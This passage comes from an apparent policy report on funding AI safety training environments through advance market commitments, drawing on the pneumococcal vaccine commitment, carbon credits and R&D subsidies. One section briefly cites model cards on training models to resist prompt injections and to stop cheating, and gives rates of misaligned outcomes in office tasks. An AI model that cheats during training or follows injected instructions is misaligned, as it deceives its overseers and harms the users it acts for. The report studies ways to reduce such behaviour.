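Tying the money to capacity works better. Under the vaccine commitment's rule, a builder's share of the fund would depend on how much it promised to supply. With a target of 400 tasks a quarter, a builder that promised 100 could collect at most $600,000, and only a builder that promised all 400 could collect the full $2.4 million. Kremer and colleagues show that a stricter contract, which pays nothing unless the supplier reaches a set quantity, can do even better. They liken this contract to the US government's 2020 deal with Pfizer, which promised about $2 billion for the first 100 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. An all-or-nothing rule could ruin a small builder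 that fell ten tasks short, so a sponsor might pay in full at 90% of the promised quantity and reduce the payment in steps below that.

A plain subsidy can still get a new kind of product developed, because builders decide whether to begin research based on the total reward. If a builder must spend $500,000 developing a grader, expects no other profit from it and keeps half of the fund after bargaining, a $1 million fund is just enough. A sponsor could use a plain subsidy for the first environment that teaches a model to criticise research, then link payments to capacity once builders know how to make more.

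A deadline on the fund also helps. Kremer and colleagues find that suppliers have more reason to build capacity when the fund loses value over time. A builder that needs four years to earn the whole fund will get less if the fund closes after three, and its older tasks will have become too easy long before then.

### Tasks maintained and developers served

Copying an environment costs almost nothing, so capacity here means how many tasks a builder can keep at a useful difficulty and how many developers it can support. Each developer has its own training software and is likely to find different faults in the environment.

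In an illustrative contract, a builder would promise 1,000 tasks and agree to replace some of them as models improved. The sponsor would reserve enough money to pay for three developers, so that a rival couldn't empty the fund while the builder was still working. A builder that promised 500 tasks would get half the reservation. The reservation should lapse if the builder is more than three months late, to keep slow builders from blocking others.

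Vaccine makers accepted a price cap in return for the top-up. A builder could accept a cheap, non-exclusive licence instead, on terms such as these:

- Every frontier developer can license the tasks for the same published fee, perhaps $200 each, even after the fund runs out.
- The fee includes any replacement tasks that the builder makes during the commitment.
- The builder offers no rebates or side payments.
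- The builder deposits the source code with an independent agent, who gives it to the licensees if the builder closes or stops maintaining the tasks.

These terms will put off builders that can sell exclusively. If the ordinary price is $1,000 a task, an exclusive sale brings in $4,000 to $5,000 at the ratio Barber and Denain report. The sponsor shouldn't match that. A developer's willingness to pay so much is good evidence that the market is not neglecting the skill, although the sponsor might regret that only one company will train on the tasks.

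A low published fee could also reduce what the builder earns from other customers. The body that buys vaccines for many Latin American countries requires suppliers to give it their lowest price. According to Dalberg, it did not formally exempt the pneumococcal commitment until August 2011, two years after the launch. Dalberg calculated that losing 2.5% of its pricing power in other markets would have cost Pfizer about $750 million over ten years, eliminating any profit from the scheme. A builder's existing contracts may contain similar lowest-price clauses, and the sponsor should ask about them before work starts.

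### The dispute over $3.50 a dose

Critics of the vaccine commitment thought $3.50 a dose was too generous. Navarro (2019), in *Research Synthesis*, collects their objections. Médecins Sans Frontières argued that GSK and Pfizer did not need subsidies of £137 million each for vaccines they already sold in rich countries. Donald Light considered the price ceiling too high for Gavi's budget, and another critic, Wilson, argued that UNICEF could have bought the vaccines for less through its usual channels.

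Some activists compared the price with the cost of production. Kremer and colleagues reply that the designers had to offer at least the lowest price the firms would accept, which may be much higher. A company can refuse a price above its production cost if the top-up doesn't pay for the extra factory space, or if it fears that richer countries will demand the same discount.

The designers knew little about either figure. Dalberg reports that estimates of production cost ranged from less than $1.00 to more than $3.25 a dose, while the manufacturers had suggested prices of $10 to $20. The designers announced one price for all companies without negotiating, partly to avoid favouring any of them and partly because of competition law, so they had no counter-offers to learn from. They did not expect a second chance if the companies refused. They also wanted both companies to take part, though one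 company's costs may have been two thirds lower than the other's. Dalberg estimates that attracting the second supplier raised the price ceiling by 30 to 40%.

Dalberg's simulations give each side some support. At $3.50, a company with production costs of $3.00 a dose had only about a 60% chance of earning an adequate return, so a lower ceiling could easily have driven it away. But a company with costs of $1.50 could have earned a normal return without any top-up if it sold about 750 million doses. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both companies stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

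Their main defence is that offering too little would have done far more harm than offering too much. They compare $3.50 with a price of $2.00 and ask how large a risk of refusal the sponsor should accept to save $1.50 a dose. Their condition can be written in dollars:

highest acceptable risk = saving per dose / (value of a dose − full cost at the lower price)

They estimate that each dose saves 0.063 years of healthy life. The value of a dose depends on what other health programmes could achieve with the same money. If another programme would spend $1,638 to save a healthy year, the dose is worth 0.063 × $1,638, or about $103. The full cost at the lower price is $3.55, which is $2.00 plus an average top-up of $0.75 and $1.00 for administration, minus the country's contribution of $0.20. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1.50 / (103 − 3.55), or 1.5%.

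| Cost of saving a healthy year another way | Value of one dose | Highest acceptable risk of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| $4,914 | $310 | 0.5% |
| $1,638 | $103 | 1.5% |
| $1,000 | $63 | 2.5% |
| $500 | $31.50 | 5.4% |
| $150 | $9.45 | 25.4% |

The paper's main text puts the threshold at 4%, but the assumption it describes gives 1.5% in the paper's table. A 4% threshold would fit an alternative that costs about $650 per healthy year. The difference doesn't change the argument, but the last row of the table weakens it, because a sponsor with a very good alternative use for its money could have risked the lower price even with a one in four chance of refusal.

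The calculation assumes that both firms were certain to accept $3.50 and that the price affected only whether they took part. It gives no weight to company profits. Kremer and colleagues note that the case for a high price would be stronger if paying more also led firms to build more capacity.

### Whether the same argument applies to training environments

The vaccine argument depends on the product being worth many times its price. Nobody has measured what society gains when a developer trains on a task that teaches a safety-relevant skill. The table below uses invented values to apply the same formula to a sponsor choosing between paying $800 and $600 for each task that a developer trains on.

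| Value of the training to the sponsor | Highest acceptable risk of refusal |
|---|---|
| $6,500 | 3.4% |
| $2,000 | 14% |
| $1,000 | 50% |

If the training is worth $6,500, the sponsor should pay the higher price unless it is almost certain builders will accept less. If the training is worth $1,000, the sponsor can reasonably try the lower price first.

A sponsor of environments can also make a second offer. If builders refuse $600, it can offer $800 a few months later. Suppose the delay costs a quarter of the $6,500 in value. The acceptable risk of refusal then rises from 3.4% to about 11%:

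200 / (200 + 0.25 × 6,500) = 0.11

Builders may learn to wait for a higher second offer, which limits how often the sponsor can raise the price after a refusal. The sponsor could reduce this problem by raising the price only after it publishes the reasons for the first refusal and invites new builders to apply.

The asymmetry is probably weaker for environments than for vaccines. A refusal delays training by months and leaves the money available for something else, whereas the designers of the vaccine commitment feared that children would go without a vaccine known to work. A modest margin above the builder's expected cost seems justified, but the vaccine calculation does not justify paying several times that cost.

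### A pilot with 1,000 tasks

The following pilot is an illustration. A builder spends $1,000 on each of 1,000 tasks, or $1 million in total, which is within the usual range of market prices. Three developers might train on them, and each has a 40% chance of meeting the delivery conditions. On average, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 developers qualify. To break even on average, the builder needs:

$1,000 / 1.2 = $833 per task for each qualifying developer

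The expected payout is 1.2 × $833 × 1,000, or about $1 million. If all three developers qualify, the payout is about $2.5 million. The next table assumes that the developers decide independently.

| Developers that qualify | Probability | Builder's income | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | $0 | −$1,000,000 |
| 1 | 43.2% | $833,000 | −$167,000 |
| 2 | 28.8% | $1,667,000 | +$667,000 |
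| 3 | 6.4% | $2,500,000 | +$1,500,000 |

The builder breaks even on average but loses money 65% of the time. The chance of losing the whole $1 million is 22% if the three developers decide independently. It could be much higher, because they may turn down the tasks for the same reason. If all three always made the same choice, it would be 60%.

A startup with a dozen employees is unlikely to accept that gamble at the break-even price. Economists often model caution by assuming that a firm would be equally willing to take or refuse an even chance of doubling or halving its capital. A builder that cautious with $1.2 million in the bank would want about $1,242 per task for each developer. With $2 million, it would want only about $975, because losing $1 million would still leave it with half its capital.

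| Version of the pilot | Payment per task for each developer | Expected payout | Maximum payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | $833 | $1.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Each developer has a 20% chance | $1,667 | $1.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Cautious builder with $1.2 million | $1,242 | $1.49 million | $3.73 million |
| The same builder with a $400,000 grant | $585 | $1.10 million | $2.16 million |
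| $900 per task for each developer's computing | $1,733 | $2.08 million | $5.2 million |

**A lower chance of delivery** doubles the payment and the amount the sponsor must set aside. It also raises the chance that no developer qualifies from 22% to 51%. The free trial batch should therefore come before the sponsor sets the price. If developers think their chance of delivery is 20% and the sponsor offers $833, none should take part.

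A grant is the cheapest way to address a builder's caution. In this example, paying $400,000 of the cost upfront reduces the expected payout by about $390,000, because the builder needs a smaller reward for taking the risk. The sponsor loses the grant if no developer trains on the environment. Firm purchase guarantees can have a similar effect. Dalberg reports that GSK agreed in 2012 to supply rotavirus vaccine at much lower prices in return for stronger guarantees than the pneumococcal commitment offered.

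The builder also has little control over a developer's plans. Dalberg cites an argument by Snyder and colleagues that the party with the most control over a risk should bear it. That supports making a developer pay the missing top-up if it keeps the tasks but doesn't train on them. The builder would then bear the risk that developers decline a licence, but not the risk that they accept one and then decide not to train on the tasks.

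Paying for computing more than doubles the expected cost if it doesn't change developers' decisions. It makes more sense when it persuades them to train. If a developer has a 20% chance of qualifying, the basic design costs $1.67 million per qualifying developer. Adding $900 a task for computing would have to raise that chance to about 43% to keep that cost the same.

The sponsor has to hold the maximum payout, because a promise of $2.5 million backed by $1 million is not credible. It would also need $120,000 for each of three audits and $300,000 for testing, administration and appeals. That would bring the fund to about $3.2 million, of which it would expect to spend about $1.4 million.

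Limiting the top-up to two developers would reduce the amount of money that has to be set aside. The builder would need $880 per task for each developer covered, 6% more than before, but the maximum payout would fall to $1.76 million. A third developer could still take a licence at the published fee.

### Other ways to structure the payment

A flat payment is easy to understand and rewards the builder equally for each developer it recruits. But the builder risks losing money if only one developer takes part.

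**A declining payment** would suit the pilot better. The sponsor could pay $1,000 per task for the first developer that qualifies, $550 for the second and $350 for the third. The builder would still break even on average:

0.784 × $1,000 + 0.352 × $550 + 0.064 × $350 = $1,000

The three probabilities are the chances that at least one, at least two and all three developers qualify. The builder now covers its costs with a single developer, so it loses money 22% of the time instead of 65%. The maximum payout falls from $2.5 million to $1.9 million. The builder still has a reason to recruit more developers, because supplying each one costs little.

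Payments could also decline with time. According to Dalberg, the designers of the vaccine commitment considered a high price for the first few years and a lower one later. That might have set clearer expectations and answered some of the criticism, but it would have left buyers less flexible if a cheaper manufacturer arrived late. A commitment for environments would have the same problem over a shorter period. A small bonus for early delivery is safer than a steep fall in price, because a developer's training schedule could cause a delay that the builder can't prevent.

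**An outcome-scaled payment** would reward environments that teach more. The sponsor could pay $733 per task, plus $20 for each 0.01 of gain above the minimum in the specificity test on an open model. If the minimum were 0.15, an environment that beat the control by 0.20 would earn $833 per task. But on a 200-question test with 70 points left to gain, the standard error is about 0.05, so chance could easily raise or lower the payment by $100 per task. The bonus should stay small unless the test is much larger.

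An auction could reveal the lowest price builders would accept. Suppose three builders pass a quality check and bid $600, $833 and $1,100 per task for each developer. The lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid, $833, so it gains nothing by exaggerating its costs.

An auction may set a poor price, either because only one builder is capable of teaching a difficult skill or because the lowest bidder is simply the most optimistic. A builder that thinks each developer has a 60% chance of qualifying can bid $556, but it will probably lose money if the true chance is 40%. The sponsor should approve sample tasks before accepting bids and ask the winner how it would pay for the work if no developer signed up.

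The sponsor could instead offer a menu of contracts that pays more to builders that promise more tasks. Kremer and colleagues find that even a well-designed menu can leave a low-cost supplier with extra profit, because the terms also have to attract suppliers with higher costs. They warn that critics who later learn the true costs may call this profit a giveaway. A sponsor can prepare for this criticism by publishing its estimates and reasoning before builders apply.

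A declining payment with a modest grant is probably best for a first pilot. Auctions will be more useful once several builders have shown they can do the work.

### What the developer should pay

A payment by the developer protects the sponsor from paying for a useless product, which a specification can't do. Once money is locked in a fund, the builder and the sponsor may both gain from releasing it, even if the product is useless. Kremer and colleagues show that a sponsor that bargains with the supplier therefore can't credibly promise to refuse. Their solution is a small payment by a separate party that has to use the product. For a vaccine, that party is the country, and here it would be the developer.

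With a licence fee of $200, the top-up in the basic pilot falls from $833 to $633. If the fee discourages nobody, the expected payout falls to $760,000 and the maximum to $1.9 million. If it does discourage people, and each developer's chance of qualifying drops below about 32%, the sponsor pays more per developer than it would with no fee.

Kremer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about vaccines. If saving a healthy year of life another way cost $1,638, removing the $0.20 contribution would be worthwhile as long as countries took at least 0.2% more doses. Even at $150 per healthy year, a 4.8% increase would be enough. The researchers suggest something like a "free sample" policy for new vaccines, but they still see a case for a small contribution when the product is hard to specify in advance.

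A developer's spending on computing may be a more demanding test of usefulness than the licence fee, since long rollouts at the delivery minimum cost nearly ten times as much. But if short rollouts cost only $384 a task, a $900 payment from the sponsor would cover both the computing and the $200 licence fee, with $316 left. The licence fee is a test of usefulness only if the developer can't recover it from another part of the scheme.

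The fee should apply only to the full set, not to the free trial batch, and both companies should certify that there are no side payments.

### Money, deadlines and ways out

A builder has to trust the promise before it spends $1 million. Dalberg found that three of the four vaccine manufacturers it interviewed considered the legally binding pledges important. Reputation can sometimes replace a legal guarantee. In 2003, Gavi forecast that it would buy 65 million doses of a five-in-one childhood vaccine by 2010, but made no binding commitment. UNICEF bought 170 million doses for 2011, and several new manufacturers had entered the market by then. A new sponsor of training environments has no such record, so it should put the maximum payout in escrow.

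Foundations can usually make binding commitments, but Levine notes that many governments, including the US government, need special legislation to do so. Finding someone to hold the money can also be difficult. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, pointed out in August 2026 that many commitments are too small to justify a trust fund at a development bank or fall outside the bank's mandate. It proposed a permanent "AMC bank" that would standardise contracts, arrange verification and make payments. Until somebody creates one, a small pilot would need a commercial escrow agent and an independent administrator.

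The contract should also state who gets the interest. In Kremer and colleagues' model, returning it to the sponsor can remove the incentive to invest, because a sponsor that takes part in the bargaining then gains when payment is late. At 4%, $2.5 million earns $100,000 a year, which the administrator could spend on audits.

Because models can outgrow a task in months, the pilot needs a much shorter timetable than the vaccine commitment did.

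| | Vaccine commitment | Illustrative pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | Up to 5 years to build capacity | 9 months to make the tasks, in batches |
| Time to find buyers | Several rounds of contracts over a decade | 6 months after the last batch |
| Time to deliver | At least 10 years of supply | 18 months for each developer to train |
| Changes in price | After a review of production costs | Only for new task sets |
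| End | Last contracts finish in 2029 | 36 months after launch, including 3 months for audits and appeals |

Even on this timetable, a task that challenges a model in the ninth month may be far too easy by the thirty-third. The builder could replace 250 tasks twice, for a total of $500,000. If it had to do this only after a developer had committed to training, the expected extra cost would be about $392,000. That would raise the break-even payment from $833 to $1,160 per original task, and the maximum payout to $3.48 million. The replacements are expensive, but without them a developer that started late would have little reason to train on the tasks.

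Making the tasks in batches can recover some of that cost. A builder could finish 250 tasks, let developers try them and stop if nobody was interested. If the trial predicted developers' decisions perfectly, the expected cost of the original set would fall from $1 million to $838,000. Real trials would be less reliable but would still limit the builder's losses.

The contract should let each party leave without harming the others:

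- **The sponsor** can withdraw its money early only if no builder has an approved design after six months. After that, it can suspend payments for fraud, insolvency or evidence that the tasks make models less safe. If the builder followed the approved design, the sponsor should still cover its costs up to that date.
- **The builder** can leave before it receives its first top-up if it repays any unspent grant. After that, it has to honour the licences and maintain the tasks until the commitment ends.
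- **The developer** keeps its 60-day right of return. A longer trial would give it more time to copy them and would leave the builder waiting for an answer.

The sponsor should keep the offer open until the published end date, even if something else becomes more urgent, as COVID-19 did for the vaccine sponsors. The pilot's contract should specify where any unspent money will go, perhaps to a later round of the same commitment.

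## Paying only for training that would not have happened anyway

The pilot pays the builder $833 whenever a developer trains on a task, even if the developer would have done so without the payment. An auditor can't tell from the training records whether the payment made a difference, because the records cover only what the developer did.

### The cost of each additional adoption

Call it an adoption when a developer completes the minimum training on a task. Suppose this happens with probability a under the commitment, and that the developer would have done equivalent training with probability b if the commitment did not exist. The sponsor expects to pay p × a, where p is the payment, but the chance of training has risen only by a − b. Therefore:

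cost per additional adoption = p × a / (a − b)

Additionality is (a − b) / a, so the cost also equals the payment divided by additionality. The table uses the pilot's payment of $833 per task and its 40% chance that each developer qualifies.

| b | Additionality | Cost per additional adoption of one task | Full cost of the pilot per additional developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $833 | $1.2 million |
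| 0.1 | 75% | about $1,110 | $1.6 million |
| 0.2 | 50% | about $1,670 | $2.4 million |
| 0.3 | 25% | about $3,330 | $4.8 million |
| 0.35 | 12.5% | about $6,660 | $9.6 million |

The last column divides the total expected spending of $1.44 million, including audits and administration, by the number of developers that the commitment persuaded. This cost per developer rises slowly at first and then very steeply, so if a sponsor is slightly too optimistic about b, the actual cost can be several times its estimate.

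A sponsor should ask whether the developer would have trained the model in the same skill by about the same date without the commitment, using tasks from any source, including its own. If the sponsor asked only about the tasks it funded, it would always conclude that all the training was additional, because nobody can train on an environment that doesn't exist.

The date matters because, on Forethought's view of the market, much of the gain may come from training happening months earlier. If a developer would have trained on similar tasks six months later, a payment of $833,000 for 1,000 tasks brings that training forward by six months, at about $139,000 a month.

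### What developers already train on

Published accounts from 2026 suggest that b is close to 1 for many safety-related dispositions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using an automated attacker to train the model to resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The model's success rate against one set of these injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI also penalises cheating during training and teaches the model to take care with actions such as purchases. In office tasks designed to trip models up, the rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for an earlier model to 3.4%.

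| Developer | Training it has described | Likely baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Applying its behaviour rules, resisting attacks, avoiding cheating, taking care with consequential actions | Very high for these dispositions |
| Anthropic | Documents and demonstrations of good conduct, plus "a diverse set of RL environments" | High for similar dispositions |
| xAI | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on when to refuse harmful requests | High for refusals, unclear for the rest |

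Anthropic found that all three parts of its mixture reduced misaligned behaviour in tests that differed from the training. The last row comes from xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). Developers don't list everything they train on, so if a model card doesn't mention a kind of training, that is only weak evidence that the developer didn't do it.

It is harder to judge whether developers would train research skills anyway. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes experiments in which benchmarks scored AI agents' alignment research. Each round of training took the agents about 30 minutes on one processor. Anthropic was measuring what its models could do and does not report training them on this work. But the experiments already had instructions, tools and an automatic score, which are most of what a reward environment needs. Anthropic has released the software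 openly, so other developers can adapt it too.

A developer also has a strong motive to train this skill. Anthropic thinks alignment progress is limited by human researchers' time, and a better research assistant would ease that shortage. The safety team can ask its own company for environments, and Barber and Denain had seen xAI and Anthropic advertise jobs building them.

The sponsor faces an awkward choice, because the skills that are easiest to specify are also the easiest for a developer to train on without help. The best targets are probably skills that have only recently become gradable, such as criticism of research after a prize has produced a reliable grader. The sponsor may have only a year or so before developers would train on these skills anyway.

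The baseline should be lower for skills whose benefits go mainly to people who never buy the model, such as repairing old hospital software. It should also be lower at developers with small safety teams or less experience with large-scale reinforcement learning. Some of these developers may fine-tune instead.

Baselines can also change for reasons unrelated to a sponsor. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* relays an anonymous claim that Anthropic had been pausing purchases of training data from vendors. 茄子 relays a Wired report that Meta suspended its work with the data supplier Mercor after a security incident. A simple before-and-after comparison of training would have made a commitment look like a failure if it had opened just before either event, and like a success if the comparison had started during the pause.

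### The vaccine comparison

The advance market commitment for the pneumococcal vaccine is the only large one with enough history to compare with an alternative. Kremer and colleagues compared it with Gavi's support for the rotavirus vaccine, which protects infants against severe diarrhoea and had no such commitment over a similar period. For each vaccine, they divided coverage in Gavi's countries by coverage worldwide. That ratio approached 1 almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine.

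They then estimated how many infants would have missed out if the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus one. For each year, the calculation is:

extra infants immunised = (pneumococcal ratio − rotavirus ratio) × world pneumococcal coverage × infants in Gavi countries

To use invented figures, if the two ratios were 0.8 and 0.4, world coverage were 40% and there were 80 million infants, the difference between the ratios would be 0.4. That would give 0.4 × 0.4 × 80 million, or 12.8 million extra immunisations in that year. Adding up the real figures gives 67 million extra infants immunised. At three doses each and 0.063 years of healthy life per dose, the gain is more than 12 million years of healthy life.

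The $1.24 billion in top-ups came to about $18 each if all 67 million were additional, or about $74 for each additional one if only a quarter were. Neither figure includes the ordinary price of the vaccine.

The choice of rotavirus was reasonable. Of the six vaccine programmes that Kremer and colleagues considered, three involved older vaccines, and many rich countries had never introduced the yellow fever vaccine. Health workers give the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine to older children, which slows the vaccine's spread. A spreadsheet titled *Counterfactual Impact of the Pneumococcal Vaccine Advanced Market Commitment* tests whether the result depends on this choice, using average coverage in 54 Gavi countries over 12 years.

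| Vaccine | Years | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal | 2010–2021 | 49% |
| Rotavirus | 2006–2017 | 12% |
| Yellow fever | 2001–2012 | 9% |
| HPV | 2010–2021 | 2% |

The spreadsheet's weighted average of the three alternatives is 11%, which implies a gain of 38 percentage points, compared with 37 using rotavirus alone. This close match is to be expected, because the weights favour rotavirus as the vaccine most like the pneumococcal one. The more useful finding is that the other two vaccines spread even more slowly, so Kremer and colleagues did not pick an unusually slow comparison.

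All these comparisons have other problems. The starting dates make the commitment look more effective, because Kremer and colleagues count from 2008 for the pneumococcal vaccine and the spreadsheet counts from 2010, although an older version of the vaccine dates from 2000. In the spreadsheet, the rotavirus period also ends four years earlier, so the pneumococcal vaccine had longer to benefit from any general improvement in health systems. Governments may also have wanted a pneumonia vaccine more than a rotavirus vaccine. Finally, rotavirus doesn't fully show what happens without intervention, because GSK received purchase guarantees for its rotavirus vaccine in 2012.

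The calculation could also understate the commitment's effect, because it starts when the vaccine became available and so leaves out any benefit from faster development. Kremer and colleagues also point to worse shortages of rotavirus vaccine as a sign that the commitment led firms to expand pneumococcal capacity sooner. This comparison makes some effect likely, but without a valid counterfactual, the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

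### Wind farms and research grants

A formal test of additionality can fail badly, as it did with carbon credits. Under the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism, a wind farm in a developing country could sell credits only if it would not have been profitable enough without them. Applicants calculated their rate of return with and without the credits, an accredited evaluator checked the claim, and the programme's board made the final decision.

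Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, examined 1,346 Indian wind farms, of which 476 had registered for carbon credits. They looked for registered farms that were larger, windier and closer to the grid than a farm built without credits in the same state and year. One registered farm had a capacity of 91.8 megawatts. Ten miles away, a developer had built a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits, in a less windy place and farther from a substation. If the small farm was worth building without credits, the large one almost certainly was too.

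By this test, 257 of the 476 farms would very likely have gone ahead anyway, and they received 52% of the credits. This share is a minimum because the test identifies only the obvious cases. If at least 52% of payments go to results that would have happened anyway, each additional result costs more than twice the listed price. Calel and colleagues found that a lottery would have given fewer credits to such farms than the official process did.

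Part of the explanation is that the Indian authorities wanted the projects that contributed most to development, which were often big farms in good places and therefore also the most profitable. A sponsor of training environments faces the same problem, because the environments that experts and developers like best are the ones developers are most likely to pay for themselves. Even the market test has this drawback, since a developer willing to pay $2,000 for a task doesn't need the subsidy.

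Officials in northern Italy scored firms' proposals for a research subsidy and funded only those above a cut-off, so firms just below it were a good comparison for firms just above. *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (Bronzini and Iachini, 2014) found no significant increase in investment overall. Small firms raised their investment by roughly the amount of the subsidy, while larger firms did not.

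Environment startups resemble the small firms, and frontier developers are far bigger than any of the firms that did not respond. This is some support for paying builders first, but it's only an analogy. Even if a builder invests more, no additional training happens until the developer also does something different.

### Raising additionality

A sponsor can start by funding only skills that AI developers neglect, as long as it judges neglect by facts that applicants can't easily shape. Wind farm developers often used subjective arguments or left out the underlying data when they claimed that their projects would not have gone ahead without support. The scores of released models, sales of similar environments and the response to a free trial batch are harder to manipulate. The sponsor should repeat these checks before it accepts each new task set, because developers may add a neglected skill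 to their standard training within a year.

Before publishing the list of skills, the administrator can also ask each developer to give the auditor a sealed summary of its planned training for the coming year, with rough shares of computing for each type of task. A developer that expects a subsidy has a reason to leave out training it already intends to do, so the auditor can compare the plan with the developer's later training on types of task that carry no payment. If the developer trains on many of those that its plan left out, the plan was a poor guide to what it would have done without the subsidy. Records of the previous year's training are less informative about the future but much harder to fake.

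With those records, the sponsor can pay only for training above a baseline. Suppose a developer trained on 300 similar tasks last year and trains on 1,000 this year. At $833 per task, the sponsor would pay about $583,000 for the 700 additional tasks, instead of $833,000 for all 1,000. That may still be too much in a growing market. 茄子 reports that Mercor's revenue rose 70% in a year. If the developer's own training would have grown at that rate, the baseline should be 510 tasks and the payment about $408,000.

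This rule suits payments to developers better than payments to builders, since a builder can't see or control a customer's baseline. The sponsor should fix the baseline for the life of the commitment. If each year's training raised the next year's baseline, developers would have a reason to train less.

Paying more to lagging developers could produce more additional training for the same money. Suppose a leading developer has a 50% chance of training with the payment and 40% without it, while a laggard has chances of 30% and 5%. At the same $833 payment, each additional adoption costs the sponsor about $4,170 at the leader and $1,000 at the laggard. The sponsor could therefore offer the laggard more than the leader and still spend less per additional adoption.

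However, the leader's model may have many more users or be much better at the research the sponsor cares about. If training the leader's model is worth five times as much as training a laggard's, the leader is the better buy even at these prices. A higher rate for laggards also helps them compete, which some sponsors will not want. The sponsor should base the rate on a developer's record before the announcement, so that no developer can qualify for the higher rate by neglecting safety afterwards.

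### Randomising which environments carry payment

None of these measures directly shows what would have happened without the payment. A lottery among eligible environments comes closest. The finding about wind farms suggests that random choice is not necessarily worse than expert choice. The numbers in this example are invented.

A panel approves designs for 40 small environments of 100 tasks each, based on a few sample tasks. A computer then picks 20 at random for the sponsor to subsidise. Builders may make and sell the other 20, but the sponsor will never subsidise them. The draw happens before builders make most of the tasks, so those who aren't picked lose only what they spent on samples, which the sponsor can refund. Three developers agree to let an auditor check whether they train on each of the 40 skills, with tasks from any source, during the next 18 months. The auditor could use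 withheld twin tasks to decide which records to examine more closely.

Each group then has 60 possible adoptions. Suppose developers complete 24 in the paid group and 12 in the unpaid group, so a is 40% and b appears to be 20%. The cost per additional adoption is $833 × 0.4 / 0.2, or about $1,670 a task.

With so few observations, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about 4 to 36 points, so the cost could be anywhere from about $930 to $8,330. The true uncertainty is larger, because developers may have similar opinions of the same environment. Payments would total about $2 million, so this experiment belongs in a second round, after a pilot has shown that delivery and auditing work.

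Holding the lottery before construction lets the sponsor measure the whole effect of the promise, including its effect on whether builders make the tasks. If the sponsor waits until the environments are built, the lottery measures only the effect of a lower price on them, and the sponsor would have to cover the losing builders' costs.

Substitution is a more serious problem. Developers have limited chips and staff, so they may move training from unpaid environments to paid ones. Suppose that without the commitment they would have completed 15 adoptions in each group.

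| | Group chosen for payment | Other group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| With payments | 24 | 12 | 36 |

Comparing the two lottery groups gives 24 − 12 = 12 additional adoptions. The real gain is six, because three of the paid group's adoptions came from the unpaid group. Each of these counts twice, as a gain for the paid group and a loss for the unpaid one. The true cost is 24 × $833 / 6, or about $3,330 a task, which is double the estimate from the lottery.

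The sponsor never sees the first row of that table, but it can look for signs of substitution. It should group environments that teach similar skills, because developers are most likely to substitute between those. It could also run two rounds, paying for a quarter of the environments in one and three quarters in the other. If unpaid environments get less training in the round with more paid ones, developers are probably substituting. With only three developers, though, a change of strategy at one company could produce the same pattern.

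### Delay, relabelling and displacement

A commitment can make things worse if developers postpone training to wait for it. Suppose the developer that values a task at $5,000, and would train without help, would lose $500 of that value by postponing but might later receive $900 from the sponsor. Waiting makes sense once the chance of payment exceeds 500/900, or about 56%. The delay would also make the commitment look more effective than it was, because training would dip before the launch and jump afterwards.

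The sponsor can remove the incentive to delay training by counting all training from the day it first announces its plans. It will then pay for some training that was already planned, but no developer will gain by waiting. It should also open the commitment soon after the announcement. A promise not to add skills to the list for two years would discourage developers from delaying training on the skills left off it.

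Developers might also preserve a problem to get paid for fixing it. Calel and colleagues describe research finding that refrigerant factories in China and Russia ran overtime to make more of a potent greenhouse gas, because the credits for destroying it were worth far more than the refrigerant. A developer could leave its model weak at a skill to keep that skill on the neglected list. Testing models from several developers, including some released before the announcement, would make this harder.

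Relabelling is easier and probably more common. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* examines a policy that gave large tax cuts to firms whose research spending passed a threshold. Reported research spending rose significantly, but an estimated 24.2% of reported spending was relabelled expenses. If the same share of the sponsored tasks were old coding tasks with a new description, the cost per additional adoption at b = 0.1 would rise from $1,110 to about $1,470. The Chinese figure may not carry over, but the incentive to relabel is similar. Builders and developers should give the auditor hashes and short descriptions of their existing tasks before the list of skills is published, so that the auditor can compare new submissions with them.

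A developer could also use sponsored tasks to replace its own safety training. Suppose it trains on 1,000 sponsored tasks and drops 400 similar ones that it had built in house. The model practises on only 600 more tasks than before, so the sponsor pays $833,000 / 600, or about $1,390, for each additional task. If the in-house tasks were better, the model could end up worse at the skill.

The contract could require developers to keep safety training at its previous share of training compute, reported only in broad bands. A fixed amount of compute would become a smaller share each year as training budgets grow. Developers may resist even this requirement, and a rigid rule could keep them running outdated tasks. A reasonable compromise is to let a developer replace its own tasks with sponsored ones if it tells the auditor, and to subtract the replaced tasks from the number that earn payment.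 The auditor should also record increases in a developer's own safety training, since a good sponsored grader might encourage the developer to build more tasks of its own.

### Paying despite low additionality

A commitment can be worth buying even when additionality is low. Ignoring overheads, it is worthwhile if the benefit of an additional adoption exceeds the cost of getting one, which is the payment per adoption divided by additionality. The lowest acceptable additionality is therefore the payment divided by the benefit. The benefits below are the invented values from the discussion of price.

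| Benefit of training on one task | Lowest acceptable additionality at $833 | Highest acceptable b if a is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| $6,500 | 13% | 0.35 |
| $2,000 | 42% | 0.23 |
| $1,000 | 83% | 0.07 |

The vaccine passes this test easily. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that it saved a year of healthy life for $83 at the initial prices. The money would have been as well spent as in a programme that needs $1,638 to do the same, even if only about 5% of the immunisations were additional. Paying for AI training could also be worthwhile when only a small share of it is additional, if a lead of a few months matters as much as Forethought argues.

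A sponsor should be careful with this reasoning, because a large enough guess at the benefit can justify any payment. A large benefit is also a reason to use any method that gets the training done. If a grant and free release would produce an additional adoption for $1,500, they are a better choice than a commitment that costs $3,330 for each one, whether the training is worth $6,500 or $65,000.

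### Warning signs

A sponsor can monitor several signs without seeing a developer's detailed plans.

| Warning sign | Possible explanation | Response |
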